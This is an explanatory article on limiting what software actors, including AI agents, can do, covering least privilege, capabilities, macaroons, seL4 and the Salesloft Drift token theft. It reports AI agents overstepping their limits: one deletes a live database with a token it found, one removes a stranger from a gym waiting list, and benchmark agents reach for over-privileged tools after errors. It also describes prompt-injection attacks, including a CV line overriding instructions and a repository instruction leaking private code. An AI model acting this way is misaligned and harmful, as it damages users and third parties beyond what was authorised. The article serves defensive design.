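# Limiting What Any Actor Can Do Instead of Verifying Who It Is

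## What it means to limit actions instead of checking identity

Any computer system that more than one party can reach needs a way to keep them from doing harm with it. Most systems start with an identity check, such as a password, a passport scan or the distorted letters that some websites ask visitors to type, which tests who is making a request or whether a human is making it. A system can also restrict what anyone may do in it. A cash machine that pays out at most a few hundred dollars a day per card limits what a thief can take with a stolen card and the right PIN, without having to tell the thief from the owner.

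These limits apply to every *actor*, meaning anyone or anything that sends requests to a system, such as a person, a script, or an AI program working for someone. Some are permissions that let an actor reach only the files or functions its task needs. Others cap the number of actions per hour or the amount of money per day, or delay a damaging action long enough for someone to cancel it. Designers of shared computers had worked out much of the theory by the mid-1970s. The subject has become urgent again because people now let software act for them, using their accounts and passwords, on instructions it may misread.

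### Authentication, authorization and damage bounding

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines *authentication* as verifying the identity of the person, or other outside agent, making a request. *Authorization* determines what that party may do. In the tutorial's airline example, a reservations clerk may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the clerk can supply, while a boarding clerk may also print the passenger list for a flight.

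Neither rule limits how many bookings the reservations clerk can cancel in an afternoon. *Damage bounding* means limiting how much harm an actor can do by misusing its permission. The *damage bound* is the most harm the actor can do before a limit stops it. A limit of fifty cancellations a shift would set a damage bound for the clerk.

An incident in April 2026 shows that authentication and authorization can both succeed while nothing limits the damage. PocketOS, which sells software to car-rental businesses, kept its live database with a hosting company called Railway. A coding agent was working on a task in a test environment, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, when it found a Railway access token on the user's machine and used it to delete the live database. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the company's account days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database.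 Guardrails fix that*. The token was valid, so authentication succeeded. It gave access to everything in the account, the broadest level Railway offers, so authorization succeeded too. A person deleting the same data from Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, but a request sent straight to the API took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to those requests. It also recovered the data, which the founder of PocketOS confirmed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

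### Why a passed identity check does not make an action safe

A password or token shows only that someone holds it. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Excluding those caused by error or insider misuse, attackers got in by abusing credentials in 13% of cases. That share has fallen, and exploiting software flaws, at 31%, has replaced credential abuse as the most common way in. But an attacker who enters through a flaw may never reach the login page, so the change is little reassurance to anyone relying on identity checks. The 13% also covers only how attackers first got in, and an intruder can obtain credentials later.

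Honest people with valid credentials make mistakes. The founder of PocketOS, quoted in heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, said the company had created its token only to add and remove web domains and "had no idea" that the same token could delete production data. Such errors can also go unnoticed or unrepaired for a long time. When Verizon looked at weak passwords and wrongly set permissions in outside suppliers' cloud accounts, it found that fixing half of them took almost eight months.

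AI agents add another difficulty because the user may see none of the steps between a request and its result. An *AI agent* is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools such as files, email, payments or a browser. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which the model calls a tool, reads the result and picks the next call. For example, if a user asks for a summary of recent emails about an event, saved to a file, the agent turns that request into a search, several retrievals and a write to disk.

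The agent can go wrong in that gap without any attacker. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, highlighted a press report about an AI assistant that reserved gym classes further ahead than the gym's booking rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had wanted a booking but had not approved that way of getting one. Verifying the user's identity would not have prevented either action, and the assistant could not put the other customer back on the list.

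An attacker can also cause the error. In a *prompt injection*, an AI agent reads text planted in its material and follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. A technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who signs as David C, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a language model to score CVs against a job's requirements (*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, December 2025). One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application, and the model may comply. The recruiter is who she claims to be, and the tool is allowed to read the CV.

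David C doubts that anyone will fully fix prompt injection, because of how language models work. Databases had a similar flaw, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers fixed it by passing the command and the user's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. A language model receives instructions and data as a single run of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing in that process marks which is which. Filters and special training make attacks less likely to succeed, but they don't add that separation.

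Christodorescu and colleagues point out that agents often need to act on instructions they come across, such as those in the documentation for an unfamiliar tool, so a flat ban on doing so would make them much less useful.

David C concludes that designers should plan for injection attacks to succeed. An attacker who steers an agent can do whatever direct access to its tools would allow, so the most important safeguards are fixed rules, outside the model, that limit what the system can do. Christodorescu and colleagues find that agents typically have access to all their tools at once, whether the task needs them or not. They also describe eleven real attacks on AI agents and name excessive permission as one of the faults in six of them. In all eleven, information or instructions crossed a boundary they should not have, which suggests that reducing permissions is only part of the answer. They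 chose the cases to show variety, so the counts do not measure how common each fault is.

Tests for whether a human is present also prove less as AI improves, because they rely on a task that people do easily and programs do badly, or on a face or voice that programs cannot fake. IBM's 2026 study of breach costs, as reported in Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), lists deepfake impersonation, the use of synthetic voice or video, among attackers' current methods. This is evidence about deception in general and does not show how often software passes a website's test for humanity.

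Even a perfect test of whether a user is human would not solve the problem. Railway's interface exists partly to serve automated scripts that customers run on purpose, and blocking everything that is not human would block those scripts too. A person can also pass the test at login and then leave the work to an agent.

### Least privilege and three related principles

If passing an identity check proves little about what an actor will do next, it makes sense to decide in advance what each actor needs and allow only that. This is the principle of *least privilege*. Saltzer and Schroeder write that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The first benefit they give is that the rule limits the damage from accidents and errors. It also leaves fewer programs to inspect when somebody has misused a privilege.

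The rule covers programs as well as users, and for AI agents the part about programs matters most. An account's owner may be allowed to delete a database while a program acting for the owner is allowed only to change web domains. If PocketOS's token had been limited this way, the agent's request would have failed.

Least privilege is one of eight principles in the 1975 tutorial, and three of the other seven also matter for what follows. Saltzer had listed five principles a year earlier, drawing on his work with Multics, an early multi-user system, according to *Security Design Principles* (2012).

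*Fail-safe defaults* means that an actor can do only what someone has expressly permitted. The argument for it is that mistakes are easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to grant a permission, a user is soon refused and complains. When everything is allowed unless forbidden, a forgotten prohibition doesn't disrupt ordinary use, so the hole may stay open for years.

*Complete mediation* requires the system to check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Railway's delay fell short of this in spirit because it covered deletions made through the dashboard but not those made through another route. Saltzer and Schroeder write that complete mediation also implies "a foolproof method of identifying the source of every request", which is in tension with the idea of ignoring identity. However, the source can be a program or an account rather than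 a named person, and in some designs the requester only has to present a capability, an unforgeable token that itself grants the permission.

*Separation of privilege* means requiring two separate parties to authorize an action, as when a bank safe-deposit box opens only with two keys held by different people. No single accident, deception or breach of trust can then open the box. This protection is lost if one party holds both keys. For example, if an AI agent can both request and approve a payment, one successful prompt injection is enough to get a fraudulent payment through.

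Saltzer and Schroeder offered all eight principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that breaks one needs a second look but may still be acceptable.

### A simple account of worst-case loss

None of these principles puts a number on the harm that remains. A rough one comes from multiplying four factors:

**Loss = loss per action × actions per hour × hours until noticed × share not recovered**

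Suppose a misled agent, or a thief with its credentials, makes five unauthorized transfers of $200 an hour for 12 hours before anyone notices and stops it. By then $12,000 has left the account. The bank recovers 40% of it, leaving a final loss of $7,200.

Each mechanism mainly affects a different part of this product. For each figure in the table, only one thing in the example changes.

| Mechanism | What it acts on | Resulting loss in the example |
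|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and task-scoped permissions | Loss per action, down to zero for actions outside the permission | $1,800 if no transfer can exceed $50 |
| Rate limits | Actions per hour | $1,440 at one transfer an hour |
| Monitoring | Hours until noticed | $1,200 if someone stops it after 2 hours |
| Reversible or delayed actions | Share not recovered | $1,200 if the bank recovers 90% |
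| Loss caps | The first three factors together | $600 if at most $1,000 can leave |
| Separation of data and channels | Whether a misled agent can start the harmful actions at all | No single figure |

A worst-case estimate has to use the highest value the system allows for each factor. An office clerk might send five transfers an hour out of habit, and nobody would think to make that a formal limit. A program with the same permission could send five a minute, which would raise the loss in the example from $7,200 to $432,000.

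Different harms call for different mechanisms, as the PocketOS case shows. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the resulting outage at 30 hours. A limit of one deletion an hour would not have helped, because one deletion was enough to cause the loss, and nobody could have intervened within nine seconds. A narrower token would have prevented the loss, and a delayed deletion would have made it easy to reverse. Estimates of recovery should also treat data and downtime separately, because Railway restored the data but nobody could give the car-rental businesses back the hours they had spent without their system.

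The formula is an accounting aid, and it rests on assumptions that often fail: every action does the same harm, actions occur at a steady pace, and the problem is stopped as soon as someone notices it. People must also be able to price the harm and add it up, so the formula works much better for stolen money than for a leaked medical file, where the first copy may do most of the damage and no one can recall it.

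The calculation also treats the factors as independent, which they may not be. Slow losses are harder to spot than fast ones. If cutting the rate from five transfers an hour to one also delays detection from 12 hours to 60, the loss is still $7,200. Detection is a weak safeguard anyway. Saltzer and Schroeder considered reliably recording a compromise instead of preventing it, but observed that computer systems rarely did this because a clever attacker can erase the traces.

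Finally, the formula assumes that each actor has one account. With ten accounts, each within its own limits, the loss would be ten times as large. Security researchers call using many accounts for this purpose a Sybil attack. Limits per account therefore depend on some way of knowing which accounts belong to the same actor. Official advice includes both approaches. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partner agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, lists privilege first among its five groups of risk. The directorate's accompanying notice in May 2026 called for both strict privilege controls and strong identity management.

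## Capabilities: permission by holding a token

Most computer systems decide what to allow based on who is asking. Each file has an *access-control list*, which records who may read, change or run it. When a program tries to open the file, the operating system checks the list for the account the program is running under.

A *capability* is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits stated uses of it. A program can read a file by presenting a capability to read it, and the system doesn't look up whose program it is. A cloakroom ticket works in roughly the same way, because its number identifies the coat and whoever holds the ticket may take the coat. The idea probably goes back to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn, according to the blog Habitat Chronicles (2017).

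On paper, the two schemes seem to record the same facts in different ways. The table below adapts an example from *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003).

| | Payroll file | Report | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | read | write | none |
| Bob | read | none | read |
| Carol | read | write | read |

An access-control list is one column of this table, stored with the file, while a set of capabilities is one row, stored with whoever holds them. Miller and colleagues argue that this resemblance is misleading because the table leaves out how permissions change and how a program indicates which file it wants. With access-control lists, a program gives a file name, which anyone can type, and its permission comes separately from the account it runs under. A capability both identifies the file and grants permission to use it.

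In practice, the lists also name accounts rather than running programs, so any program Alice starts can do whatever Alice can. In a capability system, each running program holds its own set of capabilities, so Alice can start a program and give it access to only one file. This makes least privilege possible for programs as well as for people. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that the two kinds of system are fundamentally different.

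### The confused deputy

The classic argument for capabilities is a story that the system designer Norm Hardy told in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls it nearly true because he changed some inessential details. The story is about a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can run.

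1. Tymshare kept the compiler in a directory called SYSX. The staff wanted it to record which language features people used, in a file there called STAT, so they gave the compiler permission to write to files in its own directory.
2. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL.
3. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file.
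4. The compiler passed that name to the operating system and asked to write to the file. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and allowed it. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

The operating system correctly identified the compiler as the program making the request. But the compiler was acting for both Tymshare and the user, with some permission from each, and had no way to indicate which permission it was using. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy.

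The obvious repairs don't work well. If the compiler refused every file outside the user's directory, it would block people with good reasons to send output elsewhere. Refusing everything in SYSX would block those with legitimate access to files there, and refusing only BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare's programmers added a command that let the compiler choose between its own permission and the user's. But some programs needed more than two sources of permission, and the system also controlled things other than files. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

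In a capability system, the compiler holds a capability for STAT and uses it to write statistics. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability for the destination file, and the compiler uses that capability to write the output. A user without a capability for BILL cannot pass one, and typing the name has no effect because the compiler no longer turns names into files.

*Ambient authority* caused the trouble at Tymshare. This is permission that applies automatically because of who is running a program, without being named in the request. Miller and colleagues compare it to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens by itself for the right person. Ordinary file permissions in Unix, a widely copied operating system, work this way. A program asks to open a file, and the request succeeds or fails without the program choosing which permission to use.

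Removing ambient authority does not prevent all confusion. Miller and colleagues point out that a program that holds many capabilities and tries each one until something works can still use one for the wrong purpose. An AI agent with separate capabilities for a mailbox and a bank account has a similar weakness, since a prompt injection may cause it to misuse either one. Capabilities limit the agent to those two resources, but it still has to use them sensibly.

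### Passing, narrowing and revoking

The protection depends on how capabilities spread. Most capability systems use *object capabilities*. In these, software consists of objects, which are bundles of data and code, and an object can send messages only to objects it has a reference to. The reference is the capability. An object can obtain one in four ways:

- **Initial conditions:** it already held the reference when the system started.
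- **Parenthood:** it creates a new object and receives a reference to it.
- **Endowment:** its creator gives it some of the creator's own references when creating it.
- **Introduction:** another object, which can already reach both parties, sends it a reference in a message.

An object cannot gain access to another by guessing its name. For an object called Alice to give Bob access to Carol, Alice must already have access to both. Miller and colleagues conclude from this that if no path of references joins two groups of objects, nothing the objects do can create one, so a designer can check that a program is isolated by looking for a path out.

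A holder can also narrow a capability before passing it on. Suppose Alice can read and write a file but wants to give Bob read access only. She creates an object that holds her capability, forwards read requests to the file and rejects write requests. She then gives Bob a reference to that object. Bob can narrow his access in the same way before sharing it with someone else. No administrator has to edit a list or know who Bob is.

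Alice cannot take back a capability once she has given it to Bob, as critics used to object, but she can set up a way to disable it before she shares it. She places two forwarding objects between Bob and Carol, gives Bob the front one, and keeps control of the back one. Bob's messages pass through both and reach Carol as if he had a direct reference. To end the access, Alice tells the back object to drop its reference to Carol. Bob still holds his capability, but it no longer reaches Carol, and anyone he has shared it with loses access too. Miller and colleagues trace this method to a 1974 thesis by David Redell. It cannot recover what Bob has already copied.

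The forwarding pair also illustrates Mark Miller's distinction between *permission* and *authority*. An object's permissions are the things it can access directly. Its authority is everything it can cause to happen, directly or through other programs that act for it. Bob never has permission to contact Carol, but he has authority to affect her while the forwarders work. When Alice cuts the link, he loses that authority, although his permissions stay the same. Likewise, the user at Tymshare had no permission to write to the billing file but had the authority to destroy it through the compiler.

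Miller and Shapiro argue in *Paradigm Regained* that several supposed proofs that capability systems cannot revoke or confine access neglected the difference between permission and authority, because they considered only the graph of direct access. Authority also determines how much damage an actor can do, and it is harder to work out than permission because it depends on how every program along the way behaves.

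### Macaroons: tokens that the holder can restrict

Object capabilities need an operating system or a programming language that stops programs from making up references. Nothing enforces this between companies on the internet, so web services use secret strings instead. A *bearer token* is a credential that works for whoever holds it. The cookies that keep people logged in to websites are bearer tokens, and so are most tokens issued under OAuth, a standard that lets one service use a customer's account at another without knowing the password.

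The holder usually cannot narrow such a token. To give a helper less access, the holder must ask the service for a new token or relay every request personally. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) proposed tokens whose holder can add restrictions but not remove them. Each restriction, called a *caveat*, is a condition that a request must meet, such as "reading only" or "before 3 p.m. on 8 May".

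The method relies on HMAC, a standard function that combines a secret key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code, but nobody can feasibly produce it without the key or work backwards from the code to the key. A macaroon uses each code as the key for the next one:

**sig₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)**

**sigᵢ = HMAC(sigᵢ₋₁, caveatᵢ)**

K is a secret known only to the service that issues the macaroon. The macaroon contains the identifier, the caveats in order and the last signature, but none of the earlier signatures.

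In the paper's example, a storage service keeps data in numbered chunks. It issues a macaroon that gives full access, with a signature abbreviated as 90..fc. The holder wants to share only chunks 100 to 500, so she adds that limit to the macaroon as a caveat, computes the caveat's HMAC with 90..fc as the key, and replaces the old signature with the result, f5..30. She then adds a read-only caveat the same way, which changes the signature to 0a..9f, and sends this version to a colleague.

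If the colleague deleted the words "reading only", he would need the signature f5..30, which he cannot get from 0a..9f. He can add another caveat, because that requires only the signature he has. Adding a looser one gains him nothing, since every caveat must hold. When he makes a request, the service recomputes the whole chain from K, checks that it ends in the same signature, and tests each caveat, without needing to know who added it.

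A caveat can also require proof from a third party. The owner of a private photograph can email a link that works only for someone who is logged in to another service and belongs to a certain group there, even if other people read the email. Identity matters again here, but only because the owner chose to require it, and the photo service doesn't have to check it itself.

Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of macaroons. They claim no real advantage over older systems based on signed certificates except speed and ease of adoption. Only the issuing service can verify a macaroon, because only it has the secret. Revocation still requires a short lifetime, a fresh proof with each request or an up-to-date list of cancelled tokens. Ten years later, Madden (2024) listed the lack of a standard among the reasons not to use macaroons. A macaroon is still a bearer token, so a thief who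 copies one can do whatever its caveats allow.

### What proofs can settle about leaks

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether a shared permission could eventually reach someone who should not have it.

They describe a system as a table of permissions, like the one above, with a fixed set of commands for changing it. A command first checks that certain permissions are present in certain cells. It may then add or delete permissions, or create or remove rows and columns. For example, a command might let a file's owner grant another user the right to read the file. A table is *safe* for a given permission if no sequence of commands can ever put that permission in a cell that did not already contain it. In practice, one first removes the owner and other trusted parties from the table, since they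 could give the permission away.

The proof uses such a table to simulate a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape and can carry out any computation. Each square of the tape becomes a user in the table. Each user "owns" the next, which keeps the squares in order, and the symbol on a square becomes a permission that the user has over itself. Another permission marks the machine's position and internal state. Each move of the machine corresponds to a command. One permission appears in the table only if the machine reaches its final state. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary machine will ever reach that state, so none can tell whether an arbitrary permission will leak.

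The theorem covers both access-control lists and capabilities, because the table can describe both. It applies only if the table can grow forever, which is impossible on a real computer. Removing the commands that create users and files makes the question answerable in principle. But Harrison and colleagues showed that it remains as hard as any problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast general method for problems that hard. They also found an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change. Few real systems are that simple, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes. Tripunitara and Li later corrected an error in the proof of this restricted case's difficulty in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*.

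Designers can still choose rules under which the question can be decided. O'Reilly's *Foundational Results* describes a specific system, presented in the same year by Jones, Lipton and Snyder, in which the time needed to decide it grows only in proportion to the system's size.

Researchers have also proved strong results about individual systems, such as seL4, a microkernel that uses capabilities throughout. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and processor time. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) produced a computer-checked proof that seL4's C code does exactly what its specification describes. The seL4 project also lists proofs that, in certain configurations, the specification prevents a program from changing data without authorization, interfering with other programs' access to resources or learning their information. The project's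 proof repository includes a further proof that permissions cannot spread beyond what the initial arrangement allows, a property called authority confinement.

The project reports that more than 15 years of testing and use have revealed no functional correctness defects in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code. Developers have found defects in the unverified parts, including the start-up code, so the proofs seem to account for some of the difference.

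seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. The proofs take for granted that the hardware works, that about 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors are correct, and that about 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a proper initial state. They also assume that devices able to write directly to memory do not misbehave. The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing channels, through which a program can learn secrets from how long operations take.

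Whoever sets up the system must also hand out the capabilities correctly. If two programs that should be isolated each have permission to write to the other's memory, the kernel will allow those writes. A verified kernel would not have prevented the deletion of PocketOS's database, because the agent's token carried permission to delete it.

### The theft of the Salesloft Drift tokens

In systems like seL4, the kernel keeps capabilities separate from ordinary data, so a program can't print one out or paste it into an email. Miller and colleagues contrast this with systems in which a capability is a string of bits and can go anywhere data can. Web tokens are strings of that kind, and in August 2025 an intruder used stolen ones to take data from many companies.

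Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected Drift to customers' accounts at other services, notably Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. After an intruder stole these tokens, Salesloft hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate and published the findings in its *Trust Center*. According to the findings, the intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing source code, between March and June 2025 and downloaded material from it. The intruder then entered the part of Amazon's cloud where Drift ran and took the tokens. In early September, CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into either the GitHub account or Amazon's cloud.

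*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an advisory from Google and Mandiant, reports that the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce from 8 August to at least 18 August. The intruder then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. The intruder did not need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce's core platform, because the tokens were valid. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens.

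One of the victims, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a timeline. The intruder first logged in to its Salesforce account on the evening of 12 August and spent parts of the next few days listing and counting records. On 17 August the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Customers sometimes paste passwords or tokens into support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. The first theft had therefore given the intruder more bearer tokens. Cloudflare replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

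Narrower tokens might have limited what the intruder could take. The intruder also took tokens for Drift's email connection and used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Those tokens worked only for accounts specifically connected to Drift, and Larsen and colleagues write that the intruder could not have reached any others at the same companies. At Cloudflare, which used Drift to let website visitors get in touch, the stolen credential gave access to the text of the company's support cases. If the chatbot could do its work without reading old cases, a token that could open new cases but not read old ones would have left the intruder no case text to export.

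Shorter-lived tokens would probably have helped less. A three-minute export can finish well before a one-hour token expires. Expiry might have interrupted the intruder's access during the four and a half days between the first login and the export, but according to The Hacker News, the intruder had also stolen refresh tokens, which are used to get new access tokens when the old ones expire. An intruder who can still get into the supplier's store of tokens can also take the replacements. A short lifetime is most useful against a thief who copied an access token once and has no way to get another.

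The best evidence is for limiting where a token works. The identity company Okta was also a Drift customer, and it found attempts in its logs to use a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that these failed because Okta had set Salesforce to accept connections only from approved internet addresses. This is close to a natural experiment, since Okta had the same supplier and the same theft as other Drift customers but one extra restriction. But it is one company's account of its own success, and Okta sells security products. A macaroon can carry the same kind of restriction as a caveat.

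Drift had published its addresses before the attack, so other customers could have done the same. CyberScoop reported that few companies set up these limits because the work is manual, laborious and needs help from every supplier involved. That October, intruders stole tokens from another supplier, Gainsight. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) credits the same controls with protecting the company again.

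Okta also recommends DPoP, which ties a token to a cryptographic key held by the software that requested it. That software must prove it has the key whenever it uses the token, so a copied token is useless by itself. The protection lasts only as long as the key stays secret, and if a supplier keeps keys and tokens in the same place, a thief could take both at once. Address limits and DPoP both add a check on who is presenting the token, although they identify a network or software rather than a person.

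## Cutting permissions down to the task

A capability or a macaroon can carry a permission as narrow as its issuer likes, but someone still has to decide how narrow. For an ordinary program, a developer can read the code and list what it does. An AI agent may summarize bug reports and then repair software. Whoever sets it up doesn't know in advance which tools each job will require, so the easy choice is to give it everything it might need.

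### How much permission goes unused

People and programs had too many permissions long before agents arrived. Microsoft reported in 2023 that accounts in the cloud systems it analyzed used only 1% of the permissions they had. In 2022, Koishybayev and colleagues studied 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are scripts that run automatically when, for example, someone changes a project's code. They found that 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites both figures as evidence that organizations rarely achieve least privilege.

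Neither figure shows how much anyone could safely remove. Somebody may need an unused permission once a year, such as the right to restore a backup, and the share of over-privileged workflows doesn't measure how far each one exceeded its needs. Sometimes the platform offers no narrower permission. *OAuthHub* (2026) examined 62 apps that connect to people's online accounts. Slack's add-on for Google Drive asks to see, edit, create and delete all of a user's files, although it only needs to create files and change who can open them.

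Agents add a second kind of excess because they choose among the tools they hold. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measures this excess in 544 simulated scenarios. Each gives the agent one task and six tools that could each do it, but three of them are more powerful than the task requires. In one scenario, the agent has to record an employee's new manager. It can use the normal personnel system or skip the usual checks by writing directly to the employee database. The ordinary tools also fail at first with a temporary error, such as a lost connection.

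Six of the eleven models picked a more powerful tool in over 30% of scenarios before they had tried every ordinary tool. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Failed attempts with ordinary tools seem to cause most of these choices. GPT-5.2 picked a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

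The exact count depends on the set-up. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the scenarios that October. The rate fell from 55.9% to 12.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 31.8% to 18.6% for DeepSeek-v3.2, both of which had been among the six. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 1.5%, but finished only 19.9% of the tasks, because it usually tried each ordinary tool once and then stopped to report the errors. Several of these models now have successors. The finding that failures push agents towards stronger tools seems more reliable than any one percentage, since it appeared in both studies.

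Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably stop it from using tools more powerful than its task requires. When Yang and colleagues applied one such training method to a small Qwen model, its score on a test of harmful behavior fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of over-powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at this tool use worked better and reduced it to 27% of scenarios for Qwen3-8B. That is still often enough to be a good reason to remove unnecessary tools before the agent can choose them.

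### What one task needs

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub. A user asks it to summarize the open issues (bug reports and requests) in one repository, which holds the code for a single project. The task requires two read-only tools and access to that repository. If the user connected the assistant with an older type of token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access.

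An attacker can exploit any permissions an agent has beyond those its task needs. In May 2025 the security firm Invariant Labs reported that an instruction planted in a public repository could make an agent read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A newer kind of token, limited to reading the public repository, would have prevented this. But the user may next ask the agent to repair the project's code, which requires permission to change it, and then to work on another repository. Any fixed token will be too broad for some of these tasks or too narrow for others.

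*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which a designer can apply least privilege: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step calls for the tool it has picked, what it may put in the request (such as a recipient or an amount), how much of the result goes back to the model, and how much permission the agent can pass to helper agents. Common software for building agents tends to apply it only at the first level. The frameworks audited in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) restrict which tools exist but do not, by default, authorize each call, so an agent with an email tool can write to anyone.

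A task may also have no single smallest set of permissions, as *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out. To find out when a colleague is free, an agent might read a shared calendar or search the user's email. Either permission is enough and neither includes the other, so least privilege alone doesn't determine which to grant. Yang and colleagues' reviewers discarded scenarios where it was unclear which tool was more powerful, so their benchmark leaves out these harder cases.

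Designers have tried several ways to decide which permissions to grant. The table shows how a typical version of each would handle the issue summary.

| Method | What determines the permission | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling | The user's job | Every tool a software developer may use |
| Task classifier | A model's prediction from the task description | Reading on GitHub, in all repositories |
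| Written policy | Rules about tools and the details of each request | The two reading tools, for that repository only |
| Short lease | A check of each action against the user's request | One look at the issues, after which the permission ends |

### Role ceilings and task classifiers

*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, by the independent researcher Halil Burak Noyan (2026), gives the clearest comparison of the first two methods. Noyan had a language model write 600 tasks that employees of an invented company might give an agent. In a separate pass, a model labeled each task with the fewest permissions it needed, out of 15 such as reading the database or emailing people outside the company. An expert review of 60 tasks closely matched the labels.

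*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026), the follow-up test in September, first gives each agent a role ceiling, the largest set of permissions its user's department may ever have. A classifier then reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs. The agent gets only the predicted permissions that fall within the ceiling. An engineering agent asked to summarize a page of internal documentation could read the documentation and nothing else, although its role allows twelve other tools.

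Noyan scored each of the fifteen permissions from 1 to 3 for risk, for a total of 31 points. On the 100 tasks kept out of the classifier's training, role ceilings alone removed an average of 8.65 points, or 27.9%. Ceilings and classifier together removed an average of 26.15 points, or 84.4%.

The baseline makes the reduction look larger because it assumes an agent that holds every permission in the company. Many firms already have role ceilings, and the classifier removes 78.3% of the permissions those ceilings allow, which is still a large reduction. But the measure counts every removed permission as a success, even if the task needed it, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The classifier denied at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, or 23% with the role ceiling added. If a company enforced these limits, those tasks would fail or wait for a person to help.

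Before the test, Noyan set a standard for practical use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could be denied a permission they needed, and precision had to be at least 0.90, meaning roughly nine in ten granted permissions were necessary. No setting of the classifier met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model used in its place, wrongly denied permissions in only 11% of tasks but granted too many in 42%, compared with 23% for the trained classifier.

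Better prediction may not help much, because some permissions are too coarse. Permission to read the database covers both harmless and sensitive records, and it accounted for 34% of the remaining risk-weighted excess. Noyan recommends splitting this permission before trying to improve the classifier. Google Drive's permissions are also too coarse.

None of the 600 tasks involved an attack, so the 84.4% figure does not measure protection against one. Noyan acknowledges that a poisoned task description makes the classifier grant too many permissions. The role ceiling still applies then, but it removes only 27.9% of the exposure. A third layer of rules, which forbids some dangerous combinations of permissions, had no measurable additional effect while the classifier was working. Without the classifier, it removed 11.5% to 13.6% of three departments' permissions and blocked 6% to 31% of their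 legitimate tasks.

One defense is to set permissions before an attacker's text can arrive. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, which sets the upper limit on permissions for a coding task before the agent reads anything from the repository or its tools. Helper agents can receive only permissions within this limit. The design doesn't help when the user unknowingly pastes the attacker's text into the request.

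### Policies that change during the task

Limiting permissions at the start causes trouble when the agent discovers what it needs along the way. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) handles this with written rules that name each permitted tool and the details allowed in a request to it, and it blocks anything that no rule allows. A language model drafts the rules from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent works. In the paper's example, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email.

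1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
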